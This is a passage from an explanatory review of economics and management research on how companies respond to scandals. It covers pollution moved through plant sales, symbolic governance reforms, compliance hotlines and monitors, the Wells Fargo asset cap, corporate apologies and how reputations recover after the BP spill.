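The sellers' records improved anyway. Their environmental ratings rose by 160% on average, and their chance of facing enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped by about five percentage points, against an average of 7%. Buyers were more likely to be private companies without ratings. Many were the seller's suppliers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could keep buying the plant's output. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu, one of the researchers, stresses that these sales are legal and that the ratings agencies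 apply their rules consistently. The ratings improve because they cover only what a firm owns.

This is a serious problem for studies that track repeat offending by company. A company that sold its polluting plants would seem to have reformed, even though the plants reported releasing as much as before. Because plants report their own releases to the EPA, pollution may even have risen after the sales if buyers under less scrutiny report less carefully.

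*The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift after campaign groups accused companies of misleading the public about their effect on the climate. Over the next two years, these companies' direct emissions fell by 12% and emissions from the power they bought fell by 10%, compared with companies no group had accused. Their supply-chain emissions rose by a percentage close to the two falls combined, and Brendel and colleagues conclude that this rise almost fully cancelled the cuts.

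The study leaves the change in total emissions unknown because its percentages apply to different amounts. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes directly and 50 through its power supply, and its cuts save 17 tonnes. A 22% rise in supplier emissions would add 66 tonnes if suppliers emit 300, raising the total, but only 11 if they emit 50, lowering it. The supply chain data are also partly estimates, and the accused companies may already have been planning to outsource. Still, the study is good evidence that direct emissions alone can't show whether a company has reformed.

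### Holding back bad news and leaving out injuries

During the 2000 presidential election, the conservative channel Fox News was available in only some parts of the United States. Baloria and Heese (2018), in *The effects of media slant on firm behavior*, used this difference to study firms with Democratic leanings, which could expect hostile coverage where the channel was available. These firms held back bad news before the election and released it afterwards.

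The delay shows that managers consider how journalists will cover a story when they time its release. But these firms were holding back ordinary bad news, which eventually came out, and even an honest firm might want to avoid the slanted coverage they feared. Delay matters more when people are in danger, since a company that waits six months to admit a defect keeps selling the product in the meantime.

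Workplace injuries are easier to leave out because American employers keep their own injury logs. Federal rules let them omit injuries that need only first aid. A supervisor who wants a good record can send a worker with a cut hand to the company nurse instead of a doctor, or discourage workers from reporting injuries. The log then shows fewer injuries even though the work is no safer. If a company's recorded injuries halve after a scandal while deaths and amputations stay level, under-recording is a likely explanation.

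### When openness makes a firm look worse

Many governments and stock exchanges now require listed companies to report on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. If such rules deter deception, misleading claims should become rarer. Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, tested this on 7,939 firms in 53 countries between 2007 and 2021, using data from RepRisk, a firm that collects criticism of companies from the media and campaign groups. One of their examples is Ryanair, which called itself Europe's greenest airline while a campaign group ranked it among the continent's ten largest emitters.

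In the 27 countries that introduced a rule, the share of firms with at least one flagged claim in a year rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to firms elsewhere, against a whole-sample average of 3.9%. Akyildirim and colleagues conclude that the rules helped outsiders catch deception and did not make it more common. RepRisk can't record claims that nobody challenged, so the rise alone has several possible explanations. In the table below, only the last column resembles the real figures, and the other columns are invented.

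| Situation | Firms that mislead | Share of those that outsiders catch | Firms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20% | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| After, if outsiders only got better at catching them | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |
| After, if firms also became more honest | 15% | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| After, if firms misled more and detection stayed the same | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.0% |

To choose between these explanations, Akyildirim and colleagues looked at where the increase took place. It was concentrated among large firms and those that financial analysts follow, and it was larger in countries with effective governments, free expression and active campaign groups. They reason that if firms had started to mislead more, the increase would have been mostly where nobody was watching. In countries that regulated one subject at a time, flagged claims also rose on subjects the rule did not yet cover, as they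 would if journalists and campaigners had begun to look harder at everything.

Investors also reacted more strongly. Before the rules, shares fell by 0.24% over the three days around a flagged claim. Afterwards they fell by 0.40%, though this difference is only marginally significant. For the better-documented cases, the fall grew from 0.31% to 0.79%.

The argument about large firms depends on the doubtful assumption that the firms under most scrutiny have the least reason to mislead. Brendel and colleagues suggest that highly visible firms have stronger incentives to exaggerate their virtues, in which case a rise among large firms could mean more deception. Akyildirim and colleagues also dismiss the possibility that the rise came from a change in how RepRisk collects cases, since that should have raised the numbers everywhere. But if RepRisk began to follow more newspapers and campaign groups,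 the numbers would rise most for famous firms in countries with a free press.

The average increase in detected misconduct is also less certain than it first appears. Because countries rather than firms adopt these rules, the researchers allowed for shocks shared by all firms in a country in the same year, and the estimate became less precise. The differences between heavily and lightly watched firms were more robust. From the fifth year after a rule, the increase was no longer statistically significant, which might mean that deterrence had begun. The researchers expect the rules to deter misconduct, as the deterrence condition would also predict. The study gives good reason not to treat a rise in detected misconduct as evidence of worse behaviour, but it can't show whether behaviour stayed the same or improved.

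### Telling a real fall from a hidden one

The best way to check whether misconduct fell or was hidden is to use measurements that the firm doesn't make and can't edit. An air monitor outside a factory's fence or a satellite above it records pollution even if the company leaves it out of its report. But if the monitor runs only one day in six, the factory can release more on the other five, and a satellite may not be able to tell two neighbouring factories apart. Hospital records include injuries missing from the employer's log, but they may not name the employer. Whistleblowers see what happens inside the firm, although a rise in their reports may mean only that staff trust the hotline more.

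Without such a measure, researchers can still design studies that hidden misconduct is less likely to distort. They can follow the plant and its new owner as well as the seller, as Duchin and colleagues did. They can hold scrutiny constant, as Johnson did when he repeated his test of safety press releases using only inspections that the regulator had planned in advance. They can also compare harms that are easy to conceal, such as cuts, with harms that are not, such as deaths.

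Most research on publicity relies on records that firms can influence. The table lists eight studies of what firms did after press coverage, official naming or a campaign.

| Study | Outcome | Who produced the record |
|---|---|---|
| Duchin and colleagues | Toxic releases | The plants |
| Brendel and colleagues | Carbon emissions | The companies, or a data firm's estimate |
| Bilicka and Traini | Tax rates and use of tax havens | The companies |
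| Harrison and Scorse | Wages in Indonesian factories | The plants |
| Heese and colleagues | Violations and toxic releases | Regulators and the plants |
| Wang and colleagues | Repeat sanctions for false accounts | Regulators and stock exchanges |
| Johnson | Safety violations and serious accidents | Safety inspectors |
| Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales | Abuses of shareholders that Russian companies reversed | Outsiders who could see the reversal |

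Only two of the eight studies, Johnson's and the Russian one, rest mainly on outcomes that the firm could not easily manipulate. A company can keep an offence off a regulator's list of violations, even though it can't change the list itself. None of the eight used air monitors, satellites or hospital records. Eight studies are too few to give an exact fraction for the whole field, and a different selection would change the fraction somewhat.

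### Where displacement is likely

A firm under scrutiny will tend to hide or move its misconduct when that costs less than stopping it. Hiding is easier when the firm produces the figures people use to judge it, as with injury logs and many environmental claims. It becomes riskier as more outsiders can check those figures, which is probably why the most damaging companies in Marquis and Toffel's sample reported less selectively in countries with more scrutiny. Similarly, Duchin and colleagues found that firms with complicated structures and dispersed shareholders, whose conduct is harder to monitor, were more likely to respond to pressure by selling plants.

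A company can shift its misconduct elsewhere only if someone else takes it on. An oil company can sell a refinery and sign a contract to buy its fuel, but an electricity company can't easily sell its power lines to an obscure private owner. Uneven scrutiny makes such deals attractive, because a plant that embarrasses a famous company does much less harm to an unknown owner's reputation. The buyers in Duchin and colleagues' sample paid discounted prices, especially for the dirtiest plants.

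In their 2022 draft, Duchin and colleagues suggest that regulators and ratings agencies should count pollution along a firm's whole supply chain. Firms would then gain much less from selling a plant to a supplier and carrying on as before. The change would not address sales to private companies that have no further ties to the seller. Detecting those transfers would require measuring pollution at the plant itself, whoever owns it.

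## Do governance reforms after a scandal change practice?

After a scandal, companies usually announce reforms such as new directors, a new chief executive, a compliance department or a hotline for worried staff. Outsiders can see that a company has adopted these reforms but can rarely see whether anyone uses them.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed a theory in 1977 about the gap between formal policy and everyday practice. They found that school officials adopted the standards that governments and communities wanted, while teachers went on teaching much as before. They argued that many organisations do the same, and so win approval without disrupting their work.

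Shapira (2014), in *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law*, argues that trading partners punish a company most when they think an offence came from a deep-rooted flaw, because such a flaw will probably cause trouble again. After a scandal, a company can therefore gain by appearing to fix the flaw, even if its practice doesn't change. Suppose that dropping the sales targets behind a scandal would cost a company $25 million and win back trade worth $30 million to it, while a new code of conduct would cost $2 million and win back trade worth $20 million. The company would gain $5 million from the real reform and $18 million from the code. It would choose the real reform only if the code won back less than $7 million, which depends on how well outsiders can tell the two apart.

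### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

The best evidence that investors often can't tell real reforms from symbolic ones comes from the 1980s and early 1990s, when shareholders were pressing American companies to control their managers. One popular response was the share buyback plan, which lets a company return spare cash to shareholders by buying its own shares. A plan states how many shares the company may buy but does not oblige it to buy any.

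Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. In an average year, companies with a share buyback plan bought only 9% of the shares available under it. They had left an average of 57% of the shares under their earlier plans unbought. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that companies also often left long-term incentive plans unused. These plans are supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the company's performance, but companies granted no shares under 54% of them.

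Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, found that share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, even if the companies never used them. Adopting a plan for show also made a company less likely to pass other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board. Kellogg Insight (2008) reports that the market's reaction to buyback announcements grew over the years while companies carried out less of what they announced.

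Investors did not learn, perhaps because even those who doubt a plan can profit by buying the shares if other investors will be impressed. Analysts may also keep their doubts to themselves. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions to repurchase plans* proposes a theory in which each analyst underestimates how many colleagues share their doubts.

Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance by having appointed most of its members. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had ignored their own buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac call these factors strong predictors, but the effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power lowered yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%.

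These companies were not recovering from scandals, and a buyback plan generally allows a company to buy back shares without committing it to do so. A company may have a good reason not to use its plan, such as a shortage of cash. But the studies show that investors will pay more for a company's shares because of a policy it has not yet acted on, which is the part of the theory that matters most after a scandal.

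### New directors and new chief executives

Companies caught in fraud tend to change their boards. Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, studied 87 firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of manipulating their accounts. Before the fraud came to light, these firms had fewer outside directors than similar firms, and their audit committees met less often and included fewer financial experts. Three years after detection, they had about as many outside directors as the comparison firms, and their audit committees met more often. Analyst coverage and institutional ownership did not increase, but the shares of firms that improved their governance performed better, even after controlling for earnings.

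The shareholders' response could mean that the reforms worked or that they looked convincing. CFA Institute's *Governance and performance changes after accusations of corporate fraud* summarises a study of companies accused between 1978 and 2001. These companies also added outside directors, and their later share returns and operating performance matched those of similar companies that had not been accused. The study concludes that better controls helped to repair their reputations. That is possible, but the companies would also have matched their peers if the accusations had never damaged their business. Neither study counts later offences.

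Firing the chief executive can help a company present its offence as the isolated fault of someone who has gone. Wang (2010) notes that some studies found more changes of leadership or better monitoring after a fraud, while others did not. Moore and colleagues found that investors reacted more mildly to restatements at companies that had hired an outsider as chief executive, but this reaction reflects investors' hopes for the new leader and doesn't show whether the company's conduct improved.

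### Hotlines that ring and hotlines that work

A compliance programme can fail even when it has staff. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a company that kept its compliance programme apart from its sales operation. The programme reassured outsiders, but employees could see that it did not matter, and misconduct became routine.

American law in effect requires listed companies to have a hotline on which staff can report suspected accounting fraud anonymously. Companies with a working compliance programme, of which the hotline is one part, can get much smaller fines if prosecutors pursue them. Auditors don't normally check that the hotline works. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, the economist Eugene Soltes (2018) tested hotlines from outside by contacting those of nearly 250 firms with four made-up concerns, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment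 and discrimination, and asking each firm what to do.

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes reports that he met at least one obstacle when contacting the hotlines of one firm in five, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong page. More than 90% of firms answered in reasonable time, so most hotlines did function.

Soltes found that firms with more recent regulatory violations were also more likely to discourage callers from staying anonymous, as 13% of all the firms in his study did. Recent sanctions had not made these firms more receptive to reports of misconduct, although he did not compare the same firms before and after a sanction. He also could not see whether a firm investigated the reports it received. At the security company ADT, according to its own forensic audit manager, staff reported more than 100 suspected frauds a year, and before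 2014 nobody investigated them properly. Ignoring more than seven calls over two years about a single theft scheme cost the company more than $100,000, while acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

### Monitors

In some settlements, prosecutors require a monitor, an outsider who works inside the company for a limited time and reports to the government. According to Ford and Hess (2009), the monitor checks that the company keeps to the terms, which usually means ending the wrongful practice and building a better compliance programme. The company pays the monitor's bills.

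Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, compared American listed companies that had settled with and without a monitor. They collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. Every company had admitted wrongdoing or struck a deal to avoid prosecution, so the difference between the groups shows what the monitor added to the threat of being charged.

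Companies with a monitor committed 18–25% fewer violations during the monitorship. The paper estimates that this amounts to 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which looks too high because it applies the percentages to an average of 46 violations per company over the whole sample period, about two decades. Agreements lasted only 30 months on average. At a steady rate, a company would commit about six violations in that time, and the monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

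After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. To find out why, Gallo and colleagues used software to score how much managers talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted parts of their calls with investors. The scores rose while the monitor was there and then fell back. The increase lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. Managers may have meant what they said, or they may have said it to impress the monitor.

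The Environmental Protection Agency inspected companies with monitors as often as those without, which suggests that lenient regulators don't explain why companies with monitors had fewer recorded violations. Prosecutors imposed monitors in more serious cases, so the two groups differed from the start. But they had similar numbers of violations before the settlement, and the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies on the terms of their agreements.

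Monitors rarely publish their reports, so customers and investors can't tell whether a monitored company has reformed. A good report therefore earns a company little extra trust. Companies also have reasons to want their monitors gone. Monitors' direct costs came to about 2% of net income, and monitored companies filed fewer or less valuable patents even after the monitor left.

The choice of monitor may matter too. In an interview with the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter (CCR 2024), Neil Getnick, a lawyer who works as a monitor, objected to the Justice Department letting companies nominate their own monitors, subject to a veto. He argued that companies will favour candidates who are unlikely to do the job well. He has a business interest in the issue, but companies do have the incentive he describes.

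### Wells Fargo

For nearly 20 years, the American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, with a target of eight. To meet their quotas, employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank eventually estimated that they may have opened about 3.5 million of these accounts. Some staff reported this on the bank's hotline, but according to Soltes, the officers who received the reports did nothing. Some employees who complained lost their jobs.

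In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million, and the case became a national scandal. Within months the bank had dropped its sales targets for branch staff and replaced its chief executive, John Stumpf, with his deputy. It also created a department to handle complaints about conduct.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises large banks, did not think this was enough. Its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced on 2 February that the bank could not grow until it had improved its governance and controls. Central Banking's *Fed imposes growth cap after ‘consumer abuses’ at Wells Fargo* puts the limit at about $1.9 trillion, the bank's total assets at the end of 2017. The bank agreed to replace four directors. MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues* quotes the Fed as saying that the bank had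 put growth ahead of managing risk and that its systems kept serious failures from reaching the board. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to Fed Chairman Powell on growth restriction* (2018), the Fed also wrote in its order that the bank had still not fully corrected weaknesses identified earlier by the Fed.

The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after an outside firm had reviewed the bank's reforms and the Fed had assessed them itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole action, including its remaining requirements, on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review and a finding that the improvements were effective.

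The timing suggests that bad publicity led to Wells Fargo's visible reforms and that the remaining changes came from the Fed's asset cap. In the 17 months before the cap, the bank faced public anger and a modest fine, but the Fed still found its risk controls deficient at the end of that period. However, 17 months is a short time to rebuild the controls of such a large bank, which needed seven more years even with the cap. Other pressures also overlapped with the cap, including the arrival of a new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, in late 2019 and a $3 billion settlement with federal authorities in 2020.

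The cap's design is a better reason to credit it. Unlike a fine or a fall in the share price, the cap cost the bank more with each year of growth it missed, and it ended only when the Fed and an outside reviewer accepted that the bank had met the conditions. Wells Fargo clearly wanted it lifted. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reports that the shares surged at the news, and the bank gave every full-time employee a $2,000 award (Wells Fargo, 2025). With 215,000 employees, that could have cost up to $430 million.

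Reputation still mattered, because the Fed knew about some of the weaknesses before the scandal but had not imposed a cap. It probably would not have taken such an unusual step without public anger at the bank. The scandal seems to have changed the bank mainly by prompting its regulator to act, and there is no evidence that losing customers would have forced the same reforms.

It is also uncertain whether the bank's daily practice has changed. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that Fed governor Michael Barr credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision, and said the efforts of all three would have to continue. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) published a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, who wanted the cap restored. They listed three actions against the bank since September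 2024, over money-laundering controls, fraud on the payment service Zelle and the handling of clients' cash. The Zelle case was only a lawsuit, which also named two other banks, and none of the three actions concerned fake accounts.

Warren and Waters also cited a survey by the Committee for Better Banks, a group of bank workers set up by a trade union, in which 84% of branch staff said they worried about pressure from sales goals. A union trying to organise the bank has reason to publish such a figure, and worry about targets is not the same as fraud. If the pressure did return as the end of the cap approached, as Warren and Waters suspect, it would resemble the pattern that Gallo and colleagues found when monitors left. The Fed's examination reports could help settle whether it did, but they are confidential.

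### Telling practice from appearance

Compliance staff need money and the authority to stop a profitable sale. ADT's hotline worked and received enough calls, but the company had no one to investigate them properly. The Committee for Better Banks alleges that Wells Fargo has laid off staff in its complaints department and encouraged others to downgrade allegations. An outsider would learn more about such a department from how many investigators it has and how often it overrules managers than from the fact that it exists.

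Changes to pay are more informative than codes of conduct when pay caused the offence. Dropping the sales targets at Wells Fargo removed the reason for opening fake accounts, and bringing them back would be a warning sign regardless of the bank's ethics policy. A new pay plan can still be for show, as the unused incentive plans were. Westphal's *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility* extends this argument to executive pay tied to social goals. An executive losing money because of misconduct would be evidence that a plan is more than symbolic.

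Outside checks are most useful when the company can't prepare for them. Soltes suggests that the FBI phone a company's hotline, which would take minutes, before prosecutors give the company credit for having one. Outsiders learn much less from a reviewer whom the company picks and pays and whose report stays secret.

A reform is also more believable if the company has to give up something it would rather keep, because a company that only wanted to look reformed would choose an easier one. This applies only to sacrifices the company makes freely. Paying for a monitor under threat of prosecution shows that the company wants to avoid prosecution. Its spending on compliance after the monitor leaves is a better sign of its intentions, and the companies Gallo and colleagues studied had, on average, returned to their old level of violations by then.

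## Can an apology stand in for reform, and how fast does a reputation recover?

A company can apologise in a day, but rebuilding its controls takes years. If an apology, a donation or the passage of time is enough to bring its trading partners back, the company has less reason to change the practice that damaged its reputation.

### Matching the apology to the blame

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the best-known account of what a company should say after a scandal. He argues that the right response depends on how much the public blames the company. People hardly blame a company for a false rumour, so he advises it to deny the rumour. They blame it a little for an accident such as an unforeseen equipment failure, so he advises it to stress that it had little control. They blame it heavily for a crisis that its managers could have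 prevented, so he advises it to apologise and compensate the victims. A company with a record of similar trouble is likely to be blamed more, so he advises it to respond to a new accident as if it had been preventable.

Researchers have mostly tested the theory with vignettes. They give volunteers a short, often invented story about a company in trouble, vary the company's response, and ask what the volunteers think of the company. Researchers can learn from this which words soften opinions, but not whether the volunteers would keep buying from the company. They also can't measure the company's later conduct, because the vignette doesn't include any.

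Share-price evidence from real companies broadly supports the theory. In 223 non-financial crises between 1983 and 2013, shareholders lost less when a directly responsible company apologised. They lost more when a responsible company did not apologise, or when a company apologised for a crisis it had not caused. But companies choose when to apologise. If lawyers forbid apologies in the cases with the largest expected damages, the silent companies will do worse even if their silence has no effect.

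The theory fits some offences better than others. *Reputations in Flux*, a working draft by Bundy and Pfarrer, compares companies that restated their accounts with companies that broke environmental rules. Accepting responsibility helped after restatements but was less effective after environmental offences, although managers can usually prevent both. Bundy and Pfarrer reason that admitting an accounting error shows investors that the company has regained control of its books, while admitting pollution mainly exposes it to more costs. They cite earlier work by Lamin and Zaheer in which investors reacted well to companies that resisted accusations of using sweatshops and badly to those that made concessions. This is close to the rule about victims, since investors want an apology when they were the ones misled but see it as an expense when the victims were outsiders.

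Audiences can also respond differently to the same apology. Bundy and Pfarrer give the example of Toyota, whose president apologised for a huge recall in 2009. The company kept its high place in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies, but its score in a survey of the general public dropped sharply. The recall could have caused that drop even without the apology. ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) reports that a later article by Bundy, Pfarrer and Farhan Iqbal separates a company's reputation for capability (making good products) from its reputation for character (acting with integrity), and that an apology works only in some cases.

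### An experiment with late Uber rides

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of how an apology affects customers' spending. The 2017 test covered 1.5 million American riders of the ride-hailing company Uber whose trips had arrived much later than the app had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time, though their contract gave the company no right to review the paper. An earlier analysis had suggested that riders spent 5–10% less after a very late trip than similar riders whose trip was on time.

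An hour after the late ride, Uber sent most riders one of seven emails and sent the rest nothing. The emails contained a $5 coupon, an apology or both. The apology came in three versions: a basic one, one that admitted the estimate was Uber's fault, and one that said the company was working hard to give reliable arrival times. The table shows how much more or less each group spent than riders who received no email, after subtracting the value of any coupons used.

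| Email | Over 7 days | Over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Promise to do better and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Most of these differences could individually be due to chance. The pattern is clearer when Halperin and colleagues pool the three wordings. An apology alone had no benefit in the first week, and by day 84 its effect was significantly negative. A coupon raised spending with or without an apology, but it recovered only a fraction of the spending that seems to have been lost because of late rides, perhaps between a seventh and a third in the first week.

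Some riders then had a second and a third late trip within weeks, and Uber apologised again to a random half of them each time. A second apology with a coupon made no detectable difference. Riders who got a third spent less than riders who had three late trips but only two apologies. They also took fewer trips, so the cost of the coupon doesn't explain the result.

Halperin and colleagues had predicted this from a model by Ho, in which customers can't tell whether a failure was a trustworthy firm's bad luck or an untrustworthy firm's usual behavior. If an apology costs nothing, both kinds of firm will offer one, so customers learn nothing from it. A costly apology is more convincing because the trustworthy firm expects to keep its customers longer and so gains more by winning them back. An apology also implies a promise, and breaking it looks worse than never having made it. The poor results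 for the explicit promise fit this explanation, though only about 30% of riders opened the emails, which limited any effect the wording could have.

The model also predicts that an apology achieves least when the firm is most likely to be at fault. A slightly late ride may be ordinary variation and a very late one may be due to a storm, but a moderately late one suggests poor service. In the experiment, the emails did work worst after moderately late rides. Coombs's theory recommends the fullest apology where blame is greatest. That may still be the best choice available, but the Uber result suggests that an apology helps least in those cases. However, the pattern was statistically clearest for the emails with coupons and appeared faintly even for the coupon without an apology, so it may have little to do with apologising.

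Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their field experiment, buyers on an auction site who had left a bad rating were much more likely to change it after an apology than after an offer of money. Halperin and colleagues point out that customers give up almost nothing by changing a rating, and that the offer of money may have looked like a bribe. An apology may improve what people say about a firm without bringing back their business. If so, the vignette studies probably make apologies look more powerful than they are, because they also measure what people say.

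Neither experiment involved misconduct. A late ride is a minor failure that the customer notices at once, and apologizing for it doesn't mean admitting to breaking the law. The riders would also have learned from their next few trips whether Uber had improved, while customers of a polluter or a price-fixer usually can't tell whether the firm has changed. An empty apology should therefore work better for those firms than it did for Uber.

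### Spending to repair a reputation

Akey and colleagues studied what firms buy after their reputations suffer. They used 287 data breaches at American listed companies, which they regard as largely bad luck, and 2,700 other damaging news events, from pollution to discrimination. They compared each company with others in its industry over the following years.

The companies' charitable foundations gave roughly $0.7–1.5 million more a year after a breach and $1–1.9 million more after the other events. The average company in the sample gave $378,000. The companies' political action committees, which donate to candidates, spent $100,000–250,000 more per two-year election cycle. Advertising didn't change.

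Companies' spending varied with their audience. After data breaches, companies that sell mainly to consumers gave $1.1–1.6 million more to charity, while companies that sell to other businesses showed no significant increase. Companies with large government contracts increased their political donations most. Wages rose by $600–1,200 per employee, but only after breaches that exposed employees' records.

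The wage increases at least went to the people the breach had harmed. Charitable gifts mostly go to others, and like the good works that companies advertise after boycotts, they don't change the disputed practice. The political donations may do more than repair a company's image, because politicians influence how strictly regulators enforce the law. Companies increased these donations more sharply after events involving regulatory violations. If the money bought any leniency, it would reduce the legal consequences of the next offence.

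Companies also became more likely to discuss investment in computer security in their annual reports after a breach, which is the nearest the study comes to measuring reform. Akey and colleagues focused on spending unrelated to a company's products because it is easier to attribute to reputation. Their results therefore don't show whether companies also fixed the underlying problem or only gave money away, particularly after the pollution and labour scandals.

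Raters rewarded the spending with higher social responsibility scores, which rose relative to those of unaffected companies by about 0.4–0.65 of a standard deviation after the non-breach events. Having a charitable foundation counts towards the score, and companies were more likely to set one up after a scandal. A fund that chose its shares by these scores would have favoured a company because of money it spent in response to a scandal.

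### Advertising before the disaster

A company can also buy goodwill in advance. Between 2000 and 2008 the oil company BP ran a campaign under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and surveys found that consumers thought it the greenest of the big oil companies, even though an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and about 206 million gallons of oil escaped. A national commission traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors.

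Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, compared prices and sales at BP petrol stations with those at other stations before and after the spill. In the first month, BP stations had to cut their prices by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, possibly as much as 18% of their profit margin. They also sold 4.2% less fuel to drivers who paid with a widely used fleet card. The spill had not harmed these drivers, so the drop in sales is evidence that customers sometimes punish companies for harming others. Part of the cost fell on station owners, who had no say in how BP drilled.

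Prices fell significantly less in areas where BP had advertised more during the campaign. Because BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, Barrage and colleagues used the local election calendar to isolate the advertising's effect. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, and election dates are unrelated to opinions of BP. The protection was strongest in areas with many hybrid cars and many supporters of environmental groups, even though one might have expected people there to feel most betrayed. Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign persuaded drivers to see the spill as bad luck. They conclude that a firm may have reason to advertise its environmental record without improving it.

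In the longer run, BP's share of petrol stations fell by about 6% in areas where it had advertised little. This result is less certain because it depends on comparing trends over several years.

### How long each audience remembers

The same disaster can fade within months for one group of people and last for years with another.

| Audience | Event | Early effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | Damaging news events | Mood turned negative | Back to normal after about five days |
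| Drivers buying petrol | BP spill | Prices down 2.9 cents a gallon in the first month | Average fall of 1.1 cents over five months |
| People polled by YouGov | BP spill | Rating down more than 50 points | Almost half regained in 18 months, still 15 points down after seven years |
| Consumers surveyed about brands | Data breaches | Brand strength down about 6% over two years | Still lower after four years |
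| Investors | Data breaches | Shares down 1.5% within 30 days | Lower value relative to book assets for at least four years |

The YouGov figures come from McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash's *Penalties for industrial accidents* (2022). They compared BP's rating, on a scale from −100 to +100, with a weighted average of 15 other brands that had tracked it closely before the spill. Shell made up three-quarters of that average. The abstract describes the fall as about 50%, but according to the text it was 50 points on a 200-point scale.

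Drivers came back much sooner than opinions recovered. The penalty at the pump averaged 1.1 cents from May to September 2010 and was 2.9 cents in May, so if each month counts equally, it averaged only about 0.65 cents over the other four months. Engineers did not finish sealing the well until September, so most of the penalty disappeared while the disaster was still in the news. Telling a pollster that BP is a bad company takes little effort, but driving past its station to a more expensive or more distant one takes time and money. A company's poll ratings can therefore stay low for years without much effect on its sales.

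Share prices are harder to interpret. McGuire and colleagues found that BP's shares fell drastically in the two months after the spill, but that its returns showed no statistically significant decline over the next one to seven years. Shareholders could still have been left with a lasting loss. If a share falls from $100 to $50 and then rises 5% a year with the market, its returns look normal after the crash, yet it stays at half the value it would otherwise have had. BP has also paid more than $60 billion in settlements and fines, so much of any lasting loss would be legal cost.

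In the two years after a breach, the companies' market value fell by at least $0.49 for each dollar of book assets (the value in their accounts after debts). The initial 1.5% fall in the share price (last row of the table) could account for that only if the companies had been worth about 33 times their book assets, far above the usual level. Either investors badly underestimated the damage at first, or the companies were losing value for other reasons. Akey and colleagues argue against the second explanation, because breaches are hard to predict from a company's earlier performance. Customers do seem to have stayed away after the other damaging events, as companies lost existing customers at a higher rate for up to four years. But the increase was small, and some of those events concerned faulty products, so the customers who left may have been protecting themselves.

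### When trust returns before conduct has changed

The size of a reputational penalty depends on how quickly the firm recovers. In the first section's table, the firm with a good name passed up a gain of $10 million because it had a one-in-five chance of losing $60 million, $40 million of it in reputation. Suppose that the $40 million is $10 million of lost trade a year for four years. If customers come back after one year, the reputational loss is only $10 million, the expected cost falls from $12 million to $6 million, and the offence becomes profitable. If they take three years, the expected cost equals the gain. Managers who have seen other companies recover from scandals within months will be harder to deter, even if their own firm has never been caught.

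After a scandal, quick recovery also helps deter repeat misconduct, because it restores a reputation that the firm can lose again. Slow recovery should therefore deter first offences better than repeat offences.

Whether an exposed firm reforms depends mostly on what its trading partners are waiting for. If they return after a year whatever it does, reform wins back no trade. If they stay away until they see proof of change, the firm gains a year's trade for each year sooner it provides that proof. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo worked in this second way. Drivers could not hold BP to such a test because they could not tell whether it was drilling more carefully in September 2010 than in April, and most of the discount at its stations had gone by then anyway. BP still had strong reasons to prevent another blowout, but they came mainly from the $60 billion the spill cost it.

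There is very little evidence on whether firms that recover faster offend again sooner. Akey and colleagues quote Karpoff's 2012 statement that, apart from anecdotes, researchers did not know whether firms usually reinvest in a lost reputation or whether doing so works. Their study helps answer whether firms reinvest, but it measures donations, wages and valuations, and the BP studies measure prices, ratings and returns, so none of them can link recovery to later offences.

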